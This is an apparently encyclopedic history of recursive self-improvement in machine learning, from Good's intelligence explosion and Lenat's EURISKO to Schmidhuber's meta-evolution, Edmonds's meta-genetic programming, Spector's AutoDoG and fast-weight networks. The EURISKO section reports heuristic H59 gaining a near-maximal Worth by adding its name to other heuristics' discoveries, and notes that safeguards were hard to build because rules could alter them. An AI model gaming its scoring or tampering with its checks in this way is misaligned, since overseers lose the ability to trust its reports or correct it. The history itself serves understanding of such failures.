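# The history of recursive self-improvement in machine learning, from evolutionary meta-learning in 1987 to self-referential reinforcement learners

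## Learning to learn and self-improvement before 1987

In recursive self-improvement, a system also improves the procedure it uses to improve, so one gain can help produce the next. Technical work on it in machine learning dates from 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote a student thesis about programs that evolve the procedure by which programs evolve. Neural networks that change their own connection strengths followed in the early 1990s, then reinforcement learners that rewrite themselves, and more recently language model agents that edit their own code. People have called all of these "self-improving", along with many simpler systems, so the terms need some care.

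### The basic concepts

A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns experience into changes in a system's behaviour. In a simple spam filter, for example, the procedure raises the weight given to each word in a message that a user marks as junk. The procedure itself stays the same however many messages the user marks. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that the famous learning machines of the 1950s, such as Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron (an early neural network) and Arthur Samuel's checkers program, also improved with experience while keeping the learning rules their designers had written.

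Every learner also has an inductive bias, the assumptions that make it prefer some solutions before it has seen the data. Given the numbers 1, 2, 4, a learner that favours doubling predicts 8, while one that favours steps that grow by one predicts 7, and both rules fit the data. A bias that suits one kind of problem hurts performance on another, which is the main practical reason to want a machine that can revise how it learns.

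Credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions or changes contributed to a later result. A chess player who resigns at move 40 may have made the losing mistake at move 12. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) distinguishes "deep" learners from "shallow" ones by the length of the causal chain between an action and its effect. This chain can get very long for a system that modifies itself, because a change to the learning procedure can only be judged by everything the system learns afterwards.

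The problem is clearest in reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns from the rewards it receives while acting in an environment, without a teacher to supply the right answers. The agent chooses each action using a rule called a policy, which is often a set of probabilities. At a junction, for example, the policy might give "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, and learning changes those probabilities.

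John Holland of the University of Michigan set out the genetic algorithm, a learning method modeled on evolution, in his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, typically strings of bits, and scores each one. It copies the better strings more often than the worse ones, cuts pairs of them at a random point and swaps the tails (crossover), and occasionally flips a bit (mutation). It then repeats the cycle with the new population. Genetic programming applies the same cycle to programs.

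Programs are attractive to search through because a universal programming language can express any computable procedure, given enough time and memory. Learning algorithms are computable procedures, so a search through the programs of such a language could in principle find any learning algorithm, including ones that nobody has thought of. It would also have to get through an enormous number of useless programs.

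The last concept is self-reference, which comes from logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel gave each symbol of formal arithmetic a number and coded each formula as a single integer. If 1 stands for "0" and 2 for "=", the formula 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, where the exponents are the codes of the three symbols in order. Every integer breaks down into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from 90. Statements about integers can therefore also be statements about formulas, and Gödel constructed one that refers to itself. Stored-program computers allow self-reference more directly, because they keep programs in memory as data that a program can read and overwrite, including its own code. A self-referential learning system can read and change the part of itself that computes its changes.

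### Four kinds of improvement

Suppose an engineer uses genetic programming to evolve programs that steer a robot out of a maze. Her mutation procedure gives each instruction in a program a 1% chance of being replaced. The search finds a program that works, and then she gets a new maze.

A researcher could start a robot's search for a program to solve a new maze from the program that solved an earlier one. This is transfer between tasks. It gives the robot a head start, but the search method stays the same, so it will be no faster on a maze unlike the others than it was at first.

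Or she could notice that mazes are solved sooner at a mutation rate of 3%, and change the rate herself or write software that changes it for her. Both are forms of tuning. The software can adjust the procedure's one setting but can't add another.

Meta-learning is learning that improves a learning algorithm, so that the system learns later tasks faster or better. She could achieve this by writing the mutation procedure as a small program, breeding a population of such programs, and scoring each by how quickly it leads to a solution on twenty practice mazes. An inner loop then learns a maze, while an outer loop adjusts how the inner loop learns. The outer loop might discover that moving whole blocks of instructions works better than replacing single ones, which no setting of the dial could have expressed. But she wrote the outer loop by hand, and its method for mutating the mutation programs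 does not improve as the system runs.

To get recursive self-improvement, she has to give up the separation between the loops. She could put the mutation programs and steering programs into one population, written in one language, and let the mutation programs modify each other and copies of themselves. A good mutation program can then produce a better one, which makes the next round of changes. It can also produce a worse one, and there is no longer a fixed outer loop to correct the error.

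These cases differ in what the system can change in itself, what decides whether it keeps a change, and what stays fixed. These distinctions are also useful for examining any other system described as self-improving.

| | What can change | What decides | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer | The program the search starts from | Success in the current maze | The whole search procedure |
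| Tuning | One number | Average time to solve a maze | The form of the mutation procedure |
| Meta-learning with a fixed outer loop | The mutation program | Results on the practice mazes | The method that mutates mutation programs |
| A system that changes its own improver | Steering programs and mutation programs | Results over a longer stretch, since benefits arrive late | The scoring, the language, the hardware |

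The right-hand column always has an entry, because something has to run the code and something has to score the results. A system that could rewrite its own scoring could easily look successful without improving.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The best-known argument about where recursive self-improvement might lead is older than any serious attempt to achieve it. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, first made it in an IBM research lecture, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He reasoned that once people have built a good enough machine, they can set it to designing a better one, and at that point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur".

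The widely quoted version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

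Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine implies only that such a machine could design a better one. An intelligence explosion also requires an assumption about the gains from later redesigns. Suppose the first redesign adds a gain *g*, and each later redesign adds *r* times the previous gain. If *r* is below 1, the total gain never exceeds *g*/(1 − *r*). For example, if the first gain is 10 and *r* is one half, the total never exceeds 20. If *r* is 1 or above, the total grows without limit. Whether an explosion occurs therefore depends on *r*, and Good's argument gives no reason to expect one value over another.

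I. J. Good also did not say how a machine would do the redesigning. He did have a theory of what the first ultraintelligent machine might look like inside, with vast artificial neural circuitry and a modified version of Donald Hebb's account of how brain cells form assemblies. In his summary, he asked of the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Ren and colleagues note that he gave no mathematical or algorithmic framework for the intelligence explosion.

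### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote a program to address this problem, which he had come to through an earlier program, AM. AM explored elementary mathematics from 1976. It stored each concept as a short piece of code in the language Lisp, and used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide which pieces to alter and combine. One heuristic was roughly that if some but not all examples of concept C are also examples of D, AM should define the overlap as a new concept. AM arrived at the prime numbers this way, but then stalled. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat blamed this mostly on AM's inability to find new heuristics for the new fields it had opened up.

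In 1976 Lenat began trying the obvious remedy, letting heuristics work on heuristics, but "time after time, the results were terrible." Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, and either could be more than a page of Lisp. Small blind edits had worked well in AM because its concepts were only a few lines long and Lisp happens to express mathematics compactly, but the same edits to a page of code almost always broke it. Over several years Lenat split the heuristics into dozens of small named slots, shrinking the average piece of code in a slot from 60 lines to 3, and edits began to produce new heuristics that made sense.

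In EURISKO, the resulting program, a heuristic was an editable record, like the records for numbers or spaceships, with a "Worth" between 0 and 1000. Lenat made no distinction between rules and rules about rules, so any heuristic could examine and change any other. For example, the heuristic H12 had succeeded many times, so EURISKO applied another heuristic, which was to generalise whatever succeeds often, and replaced an AND in H12's conditions with an OR. The new version's conditions were met far more often, but it was never actually relevant, so EURISKO deleted it. EURISKO then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against ever replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and followed each with only some probability while it collected data on them. It permanently kept the rule about AND and OR and a variant of another, and so made a very small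 improvement to how it improved itself.

EURISKO's most famous result came from Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame in which players design a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts and a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. Over about 1,300 hours of computing, EURISKO altered the fleets, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons, and won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, but a new EURISKO fleet won in 1982. Lenat acknowledged that the program had found loopholes in the rules rather than principles of naval warfare. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships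 that needed 99, and the first hit still left enough people to run the ship.

Results in other domains were mixed. In a simulation of biological evolution, EURISKO learned which mutations tend to help when they occur together. Lenat reports that evolution made little progress under random mutation but progressed quickly under the learned rules. This is the closest he comes to testing whether a learned improver beats an unlearned one, but he gives no figures. In chip design, the program found a compact device that computes two logical functions at once. In mathematics, 500 hours of running yielded about 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat had also written the program's main control loop as editable records so that EURISKO could rewrite it, but every such rewrite led to bugs.

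One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon had a Worth of 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat could not see why it rated so highly, so he monitored it. He found that whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers and so shared the credit. Safeguards were hard to devise because the rules had full access to the code and could have altered the safeguards too. Lenat finally set aside a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

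Lenat also judged the heuristics himself. Every morning, after a night's run, he went through the wargame heuristics, deleted those he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited the 1981 win 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and added that neither could have won alone. According to Ren and colleagues, a group that includes Schmidhuber, Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis criticized this dependence on the user, who supplied the evaluation because the program had no closed system of credit assignment of its own. Lenat's own account supports the criticism. A contributor to the online discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* thinks Lenat probably won the tournament with EURISKO as little more than a calculating aid. That is a guess from someone who admits to not knowing the game, and it conflicts with Lenat's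 statement that the program came up with all the innovative designs.

Ken Haase of MIT partly rebuilt both programs and then made a different criticism. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) argued that a program can keep making discoveries only if it can feed the concepts it forms back into the process that formed them. AM failed to meet this condition in its most celebrated result. One of its heuristics turned every list into a standard list of identical tokens, so that any two lists of the same length came out equal. Lenat named these standard lists "Numbers", and AM went on to arithmetic. But the heuristic recognised only a handful of built-in patterns and could do nothing with its own output, so it fired only once. In Haase's view, much of the meaning had come from the name. His condition applies equally to any system meant to keep improving its own improver.

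Nobody at the time compared EURISKO's performance with and without its learned heuristics. Lenat also reported no measurement of whether early heuristics made later ones easier to find, which recursive self-improvement would require. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, similarly called AM a methodological failure because there were no follow-up studies into why it worked and why it stopped. For decades, outsiders could not check EURISKO because Lenat kept the code to himself. White_Flame (2023) recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the code turned up in a Stanford archive after his death. seveno4 gives instructions for running it today in the code repository *EURISKO*, so the comparison is now possible.

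### Holland's bucket brigade and Cramer's evolved programs

Holland had meanwhile worked out a way of assigning credit without a human judge. In his classifier systems, many simple condition-action rules compete to act. Each rule has a strength and bids a fraction of it for the right to act. The winner passes its bid to the rule that acted just before it and created the conditions for it to act. A reward from the environment goes to whatever rule is active when it arrives. Holland named the scheme the bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire.

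Suppose two rules, A and B, always act in that order and lead to a reward of 100. Both start with a strength of 100 and bid a tenth of it. In the first round, A gives 10 to its predecessor and receives 10 from B, so it stays at 100. B gives 10 to A and receives the reward, rising to 190. In the second round, B bids 19, so A rises to 109, gaining strength for its part in the success. A genetic algorithm then breeds new rules from the strong ones. H59's trick would not work here, because a rule cannot alter the recorded strengths and gains only what another rule or the environment gives it. Long chains learn slowly because credit moves back only one link per repetition. The procedures for assigning credit and breeding rules both stay fixed.

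In 1985 Nichael Cramer, of Texas Instruments, applied the genetic algorithm to programs. Crossover easily breaks code, because a cut at a random point usually leaves two meaningless halves. Cramer wrote his programs as trees, in which each branch is a complete expression, and let crossover swap whole branches, so that every offspring was a valid program. He used a small language whose loops run a number of times set in advance, so every program halts and is easy to score, but the language cannot express every computable function. Starting from random programs, his system evolved ones that multiply two numbers, giving partial credit for signs of progress such as an output that depended on the inputs.

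Cramer's programs evolved, but the crossover that produced them stayed fixed. Schmidhuber's (1987) thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, aimed to make the crossover evolve as well. It lists EURISKO and genetic algorithms among its sources of ideas.

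## Evolving the procedure that evolves programs (1987)

The thesis grew out of a student project at the Technical University of Munich. Schmidhuber and two fellow students, D. Dickmanns and A. Winklhofer, used a genetic algorithm to evolve programs in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical facts and rules. Schmidhuber (1994) recalled in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* that the programs could vary in length and solved simple tasks. Unlike Cramer's language, Prolog is universal, so some programs never halt, and anyone scoring them has to cut them off. Schmidhuber dates the project to 1986, but Langdon's *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for D Dickmanns* lists the students' report under 1987.

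Schmidhuber called the project's mutation and crossover "trivial", and he soon wanted the system to learn better ones. In May 1987 he completed a 62-page diploma thesis on this, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*. He argued in the abstract that no small set of algorithms can capture learning. In his view, a learner needs many strategies, each suited to some context, so it should learn the strategies too. It should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies used to solve it. The same reasoning applies to the strategies for improving strategies, which explains the thesis's subtitle, "The meta-meta-meta...-hook".

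### Meta-evolution

Meta-evolution, one of the thesis's two proposals, stacks pools of programs in levels. Programs in the lowest pool attempt the task. Programs in the next pool take other programs as input and return altered ones, as mutation and crossover do in ordinary genetic programming. Programs in the pool above that alter those programs, and so on without limit. The reward for a program in any of the higher pools depends on the performance of the programs below it.

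A toy example shows how the credit would be passed on. Suppose the task is to turn 2 into 13 using two instructions, A (add 1) and D (double), and there are two parent programs, ADDD and DDDA. ADDD produces 3, 6, 12 and then 24, so it misses by 11. DDDA produces 4, 8, 16 and then 17, so it misses by 4.

The pool above contains two recombination operators. Splice keeps the first two instructions of one parent and attaches whatever follows the second instruction in the other. Clip does the same and then deletes the last instruction. Each operator makes two offspring, one starting from each parent:

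| | Programs | Results | Errors | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parents | ADDD, DDDA | 24, 17 | 11, 4 | 7.5 |
| Offspring of Splice | ADDA, DDDD | 13, 32 | 0, 19 | 9.5 |
| Offspring of Clip | ADD, DDD | 12, 16 | 1, 3 | 2 |

If an operator's reward is the drop in average error, Clip earns 5.5 and Splice earns −2. Suppose that Editor, a program one pool higher, made Clip by adding the deletion step to Splice. A natural reward for Editor is the difference between Clip's reward and Splice's, which is 7.5. The program that wrote Editor would in turn earn a reward based on that 7.5.

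Clip has received the credit, even though Splice solved the task. In the next generation, Clip turns ADD and DDD into AD and DD, which give 6 and 8, and the average error goes back up from 2 to 6. The programs will keep shrinking as long as Clip is in use. Rewarding each operator for its best offspring would favour Splice here, but it would also favour any operator that got lucky once.

Distinguishing a good program from a lucky one takes repeated trials, and the number of trials multiplies with each level. If scoring an operator fairly takes 20 offspring, and scoring Editor fairly takes 20 operators, then scoring Editor takes 400 program runs, and scoring the program that wrote Editor takes 8,000. Schmidhuber later complained that in systems where one fixed learning algorithm adjusts the settings of another, the additional level "typically just defers the credit assignment problem". Much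 the same complaint applies to a hierarchy of pools, because any actual run has a topmost pool that only some fixed procedure can change.

### Collapsing the levels

Schmidhuber came to find the explicit levels unnatural. He also proposed collapsing them into one, using self-referential associating learning mechanisms (SALMs). In the toy case, ADDD, Splice, Clip and Editor would all sit in a single pool, with no separate pool at the top. According to Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, the "prototypical" version, PSALM, was meant to maximise payoff, so it was a reinforcement learner.

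Besides access to its own code, such a system needs what Schmidhuber called evolutionary pressure to make it organise itself to suit its environment. He implemented a simple language that could refer to and extend itself, applied such pressure to it, and obtained a few empirical results.

He wrote in the abstract that the results did not show any concrete case of self-reference. He also judged that the available computers were clearly too weak to make "semantic self-reference" likely within a reasonable time. By this he presumably meant useful self-reference, as opposed to code that happens to point at itself. He described the thesis as inspiration more than practical guidance.

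Seven years later Schmidhuber wrote that the one-level version had lacked a "convincing global credit assignment strategy", so weak hardware was probably not the main problem. A faster computer would have tried more self-modifications per hour without getting any better at separating the good ones from the bad. Credit assignment is also harder with one level than with many, because a hierarchy at least gives each operator a pool below it on which it can be tested. In a single pool, an edit to an editor may help only much later, by which time dozens of other edits have affected the result.

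Langdon's bibliography lists Holland's bucket brigade among the keywords for *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*. The bucket brigade assigns credit without a hierarchy, but it never compares the whole system's reward before and after a change to how the system learns. A self-modifying system needs some comparison of this kind.

By January 1995, when he revised his 1994 report, Schmidhuber had turned against evolutionary methods more broadly. He called random mutation and crossover "dumb" because they never adapt to the problem. He also objected that earlier learning methods treat experience as repeatable, whereas a system with a single life can't return to the start to compare two versions of itself. Finally, he complained that these methods ignore the time spent learning when they measure performance. For example, if a crossover operator takes six hours to evolve and cuts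 a ten-hour search to five, the whole process takes an hour longer than the original search, though reusing the operator in later searches could make up the time. As an alternative, he proposed incremental self-improvement, which counts all the time the learner spends.

I think the objection about repeatable experience is weak for the problems people usually tackle with genetic programming, because a programmer can run a candidate program on the same test cases as often as she likes. The objection about the amount of computation is harder to answer, and it applies to every scheme with evolving operators.

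### Edmonds's test on the parity problem

Bruce Edmonds of Manchester Metropolitan University built a short version of the hierarchy, with one evolving pool of operators above the pool of programs. His paper *Meta-Genetic Programming*, which doesn't cite the 1987 thesis, represents both programs and operators as trees. An operator receives two parent trees, each with a marked point. Its instructions can move a mark along the branches, keep only the marked branch, or paste one marked branch over another. An operator for ordinary crossover needs only three symbols: the paste instruction and two randomly marked parents.

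The first trials failed in much the same way that Clip fails. To find out why, Edmonds applied 200 random operators to 10,000 random programs. The average fitness rose from 4.01 to 4.06, slightly less than if he had just copied the fitter programs more often. The standard deviation of fitness fell from 0.64 to 0.58, and the average depth of the program trees fell from 7 to 6.15. The operators were reducing the variety that later progress would depend on. Those equivalent to ordinary crossover preserved variety well, but they lowered fitness by about 2% on average, so a score based on short-term gains would have eliminated them. Edmonds suggested that an occasional sharp improvement may matter more than the average one.

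Edmonds had to solve the problem of variety by hand before the evolution of operators could start to work. He removed the cutting instruction and the random marks from the operators' language. Without random marks, the evolving operators could no longer express ordinary crossover.

The main test was the four-input parity problem, in which a program must decide whether the number of 1s among four bits is even, using only AND, OR and NOT. A program's fitness was the number of the 16 possible inputs it got right, minus a small penalty for depth. Edmonds ran ordinary genetic programming with 600 programs, and meta-genetic programming with 600 programs and 200 operators. Ten fixed operators, nine for crossover and one for copying, bred the 200 evolving ones. Nothing in the system could change those ten, so this is the "fixed outer loop" kind of meta-learning.

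An operator's fitness was the average proportional change it made in the fitness of the programs it worked on, smoothed over three generations. Edmonds had to heavily discount operators that merely copied a parent. Most operators that changed programs made them worse, so without the discount the copying operators would have scored higher and quickly taken over the pool.

| Best of six runs | Generations to a perfect program | Evaluations | Minutes |
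| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary genetic programming | 93 | 55,800 | 2,380 |
| Meta-genetic programming | 36 | 28,800 | 1,050 |

The comparison counts both the evaluations of the operators and the minutes spent evolving them, so it addresses Schmidhuber's complaint about hidden computation. Ordinary genetic programming was ahead at first but then leveled off, while the version with evolving operators kept improving.

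This is still weak evidence that evolving the operators helped. Edmonds calls the best runs typical but gives no averages over the six. The two systems also selected parents differently: meta-genetic programming used a ranking that greatly magnified small differences in fitness, while the ordinary version, which did worse with ranking, used a milder method. The most useful control would have been a third system with the same operator language and ranking, but a frozen pool of random operators. If it had done equally well, the language and the ranking would explain the improvement. Edmonds also didn't try the evolved operators on a second problem, so it's unclear whether they had become better at improving programs in general or only programs for this problem.

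The method was also brittle. Operators that paste several times can make programs grow explosively, so Edmonds capped program depth at 15. When he lowered the cap to 14, progress stopped once programs reached it, after about 40 generations. This suggests that the operators had evolved largely to make programs deeper, which helps with parity because good solutions are much more common among deep trees. Edmonds conjectured that the technique would be useful on hard problems and a waste of effort on easy ones.

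He also sketched a single population acting on itself, with something like the bucket brigade to share credit. This is close to the idea of collapsing the levels. He doubted it would work best, because the same operators are unlikely to be ideal for altering both operators and ordinary programs. He left this design for future research.

### Programs that make their own offspring

Lee Spector of Hampshire College had by then started on a version of this idea, which he calls autoconstructive evolution. Each program both attempts the task and contains the code that produces its children, so crossover and mutation are no longer separate objects with their own scores. A way of reproducing spreads if the children it produces do well enough at the task to become parents themselves. Spector's motive, he wrote in *Towards practical autoconstructive evolution* (2010), was that researchers have "very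 little clue" about the best way to generate offspring even in standard genetic programming.

Spector designed a programming language, Push, partly for this purpose. A Push program keeps its data on separate stacks, one for each type, such as integers or text. Code is also a type, so a program can leave an answer on one stack and the code for a child program on another. An instruction does nothing if the data it needs is missing, so even heavily scrambled programs still run.

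An early system, Pushpop, solved only simple problems, such as finding the formula 5*x*² + *x* − 2 from examples. *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (Spector, McPhee and colleagues, 2016) introduced AutoDoG, which could solve a harder one. To make a child, AutoDoG picks two parents and runs one of them, giving it access to the code of both. The running parent can copy, delete, duplicate or randomise parts of this code, and whatever it leaves on top of the relevant stack becomes the child.

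The main danger is cloning. A program that does fairly well and copies itself exactly will soon fill the population, and evolution stops. (Edmonds's discount for copying operators dealt with a similar problem.) Adding human-designed mutation to the clones would remove the pressure on programs to produce variation themselves, so AutoDoG instead tests every new program before admitting it. The program makes several temporary children, with itself as the mate, and these must differ from it and from each other, some by more than others. If it fails, AutoDoG tries a random program in its place, and if that fails too, an empty one.

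The benchmark task was to print a text with every space replaced by a line break and to return the number of non-whitespace characters. AutoDoG found a general solution in about 5–10% of runs, compared with about 50% for the best previous systems, which used operators designed by people. Random generation without evolution had never produced a solution, so AutoDoG's successes were not due to chance alone.

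Spector and colleagues also looked for signs that the methods of reproduction were evolving. In one successful run of AutoDoG and one of ordinary genetic programming, they measured how many edits separated each child from its parent. In the ordinary run, the distances settled into a steady range below about 200. In the AutoDoG run, half of the distances were below 20, but others reached nearly 2,500, and the distances formed clusters that appeared and disappeared. One lineage produced shorter and shorter programs, from a length of about 100 in generation 25 to almost nothing by generation 75, and then died out, as a population bred by Clip would. The lineage that eventually solved the problem descended from a random program that AutoDoG had inserted in generation 91, after another program failed the test for variety.

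These observations make it likely that the ways of reproducing changed during the run. The edit distances don't show whether they improved, since a big change to a child may be good or bad. One could test this by applying reproduction code from early and late in a run to the same parents and comparing the children. Spector and colleagues call their evidence anecdotal and say they don't know which of AutoDoG's new features made the difference. One candidate is its method of selecting parents, which is unrelated to self-modification and also helps ordinary genetic programming. AutoDoG goes through the test cases in random order and keeps only the programs that do best on each.

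AutoDoG lets programs change more than meta-genetic programming does, because no fixed set of operators modifies the code that produces offspring. The method of choosing parents, the test for variety, the supply of random replacements and the Push language itself stay fixed. In slides from the following year, Spector (2017) described autoconstructive evolution as "like genetic programming, but harder and less successful", and added, with a question mark, that it might have greater potential.

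## Neural networks that change their own weights (1990–1993)

A program such as ADDD can only change in jumps. Replacing an A with a D may fix the program or ruin it, and nothing in the code indicates which, so a system that evolves programs has to test each change. Neural networks offered a way to avoid this problem. A network consists of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a weight, a real number. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and turns the sum into an outgoing signal. The weights determine what the network computes, so Schmidhuber regards them as its program. Unlike an instruction, a weight can change by a tiny amount, which usually changes the output by only a tiny amount.

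Gradient descent uses this. Suppose a connection with a weight of 0.5 receives an input of 2 and produces 1 when it should produce 3. Its error, defined as half the square of the shortfall, is 2. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is −(3 − 1) × 2 = −4, so the error falls as the weight rises. Raising the weight by 0.4, a tenth of the slope's size, gives 0.9. The output is now 1.8 and the error 0.72. The backpropagation algorithm uses the chain rule of calculus to find the slope for every weight in a large network at once, without testing other weight values.

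Gradient descent can improve a network's learning rule as well as its weights. If the rule is a smooth formula for changing the weights, and the formula contains adjustable numbers, the chain rule gives the slope of the error with respect to those numbers too.

### A learning rule with adjustable parameters

Yoshua Bengio, then a doctoral student at McGill University in Montreal, was dissatisfied with backpropagation, partly because brains are unlikely to use it. Bengio (1991), in *Artificial Neural Networks and their Application to Sequence Recognition*, proposed searching for a more biological rule automatically. The rule in his experiments had seven parameters, θ₀ to θ₆:

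Δ*w* = θ₀ + θ₁·*pre* + θ₂·*post* + θ₃·*mod* + θ₄·*pre*·*mod* + θ₅·*pre*·*post* + θ₆·*pre*·*w*

Here Δ*w* is the change to a connection's weight *w*, *pre* is the activity of the unit that sends the signal, and *post* is the total input to the unit that receives it. The activity of a third unit, *mod*, regulates how much the connection learns. Bengio took the products from neuroscience. For example, the θ₅ term expresses Hebb's idea that a connection strengthens when the units at both ends are active, and the θ₆ term can make a connection weaken with use. Many connections share the same parameters, so a parameter can't be tailored to a single connection.

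To see how training works, suppose every parameter except θ₄ is zero and a connection's weight *w* starts at 0. In one lesson, *pre* is 1 and *mod* is 2, so the weight becomes 2θ₄. If an input of 1 should now produce an output of 1, the error is ½(1 − 2θ₄)². At θ₄ = 0.1 the slope is −1.6, so a larger θ₄ would have reduced the error. The inner loop changes *w* during the lesson, and the outer loop changes θ₄ afterwards.

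Bengio first tested the rule on a model of the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gill when something disturbs it. He copied a circuit that neuroscientists had proposed for this reflex and trained the rule until the network reproduced five known effects of experience. One was conditioning, in which a weak stimulus that regularly comes before a strong one begins to trigger the full response. Another was blocking, in which a second weak stimulus, added after conditioning to the first, gains hardly any ability to trigger the response. Training took 1,000 rounds, and Bengio had to allow different parameters for two kinds of neuron. Gradient descent could therefore fit a learning rule to behaviour specified in advance, but Bengio did not try the rule on anything new.

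He did so in a second test, with his brother Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier. Their small networks had to learn logic functions of two inputs. In each round, they gave the network random weights, trained it on 800 examples, and then adjusted the rule. Some of the functions, such as AND, are linearly separable, so a network can compute them without hidden units between its inputs and its output. XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true, requires at least one hidden unit. It isn't obvious how much a hidden unit contributed to an error, so the team added return paths whose units regulated learning on the forward connections.

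Rules trained on a single function, or on four separable ones, worked on new separable functions but failed on new non-separable ones. A rule trained on four separable functions and one non-separable function worked on both kinds. That rule did generalise, but on a very small scale. Of the 16 logic functions of two inputs, only XOR and its negation are non-separable, so training on one leaves only the other as a new test. Bengio also mentions that the philosopher David Chalmers had used a genetic algorithm to evolve learning rules for a single neuron, and that these needed at least ten training tasks to generalise.

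The search depended heavily on its starting values. The best ones that Bengio's team found set θ₄ to 1 and the other parameters to 0. For the output unit, this is the delta rule, a standard method that changes each weight in proportion to its input multiplied by the error. The parameters needed further training from there, but gradient descent mainly refined a known rule. In a harder test with two hidden units and no direct connection from input to output, the trained rule succeeded from more than 70% of random starting weights.

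Bengio's rule falls somewhere between tuning and meta-learning. The outer loop can adjust seven parameters, which together can express quite different ways of learning, but it can't add an eighth. In *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule*, Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1994) used a method that can also change the formula. Learned optimisers, which later researchers trained to replace the standard formulas for updating weights, take the same approach with far more parameters. In all of these systems, the outer loop stays fixed.

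### One network that programs another

In an ordinary network, training changes the weights slowly, and they then stay fixed while the network processes a sequence of inputs. To remember earlier inputs, the network needs connections that loop back to earlier units and keep activity circulating. A network with such loops is called recurrent. Irie and Schmidhuber (2022) note in *Learning to Control Rapidly Changing Synaptic Connections* that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the loops in 1943 as a substitute for changes in the connections themselves. In 1981 the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg emphasised the importance of connections that change quickly, whose strengths are now called fast weights.

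*Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991) showed how to train one network to control the fast weights of another. At each time step, the outputs of a slow network determine how the weights of a fast network change, and the fast network produces the answers. Neither network has loops, but the fast network can respond differently to the same input at different times because the slow network has changed the fast network's weights in response to earlier inputs.

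The simplest arrangement gives the slow network one output for each fast weight. If the fast network has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the slow network needs 10,000 outputs. Schmidhuber's alternative needs only 200, one for each unit in the fast network. Each weight changes by the product of the slow network's values for the two units it connects. Together, these products form a grid called an outer product.

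Suppose the fast network has two inputs and two outputs, and all four weights start at 0. The slow network produces the values (1, 2) for the inputs and (3, −1) for the outputs:

| Change to the weight | From input 1 | From input 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To output 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| To output 2 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 2 × (−1) = −2 |

The fast network now responds to an input of (1, 0) with (3, −1), and to (0, 1) with (6, −2). The second response is double the first because one outer product can't set the two columns independently. A second step can change one column without changing the other. If the slow network next produces (0, 1) and (−5, 6), it adds −5 and 6 to the second column. An input of (0, 1) then gives (1, 4), while (1, 0) still gives (3, −1). This example omits a function that the real system applied to each new weight to keep it between 0 and 1.

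The outer-product formula had already appeared in 1991, although Schmidhuber's later survey mentions outer products only in connection with a 1993 paper. The general idea of one network changing another's weights was not entirely new. According to Schmidhuber, K. Möller and S. Thrun had published an essentially identical equation for the weight changes in 1990. Schmidhuber's contribution was the exact gradient for this kind of system when its inputs and desired outputs vary over time.

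Only the fast network's outputs have targets, so the slow network gets no direct signal about which weight changes are right. The training procedure instead traces each output error back to the fast weights, and from there to the slow weights that set them, perhaps many steps earlier. One way to do this is to keep a running record of how much each slow weight has affected each fast weight. With 10,000 fast weights and 20,000 slow ones, the record contains 200 million numbers, and the procedure must update all of them at every step.

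Klaus Bergner, a student in Munich, ran two experiments. In one, the networks received a random stream of the symbols A, B and C, and the output had to switch on only at the first B after an A, however many steps separated them. The system learned the task within 300 time steps with one slow output per fast weight, and within 800 with outer products. In the other experiment, a driver parked in one of three spaces, and the system later had to report which one, despite random signals from the environment. Learning this took up to 6,000 steps with one slow output per fast weight.

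These experiments tested memory, since the system had to retain which symbol or parking space had come up last. Its success showed that gradient descent can teach one network to write useful information into another's weights. A network with *H* units can have about *H*² connections, so its weights can potentially hold much more information than the activity of its units, an advantage that *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* also stresses. Bergner's experiments did not test whether what the slow network had learned could help the fast network acquire a new skill more quickly.

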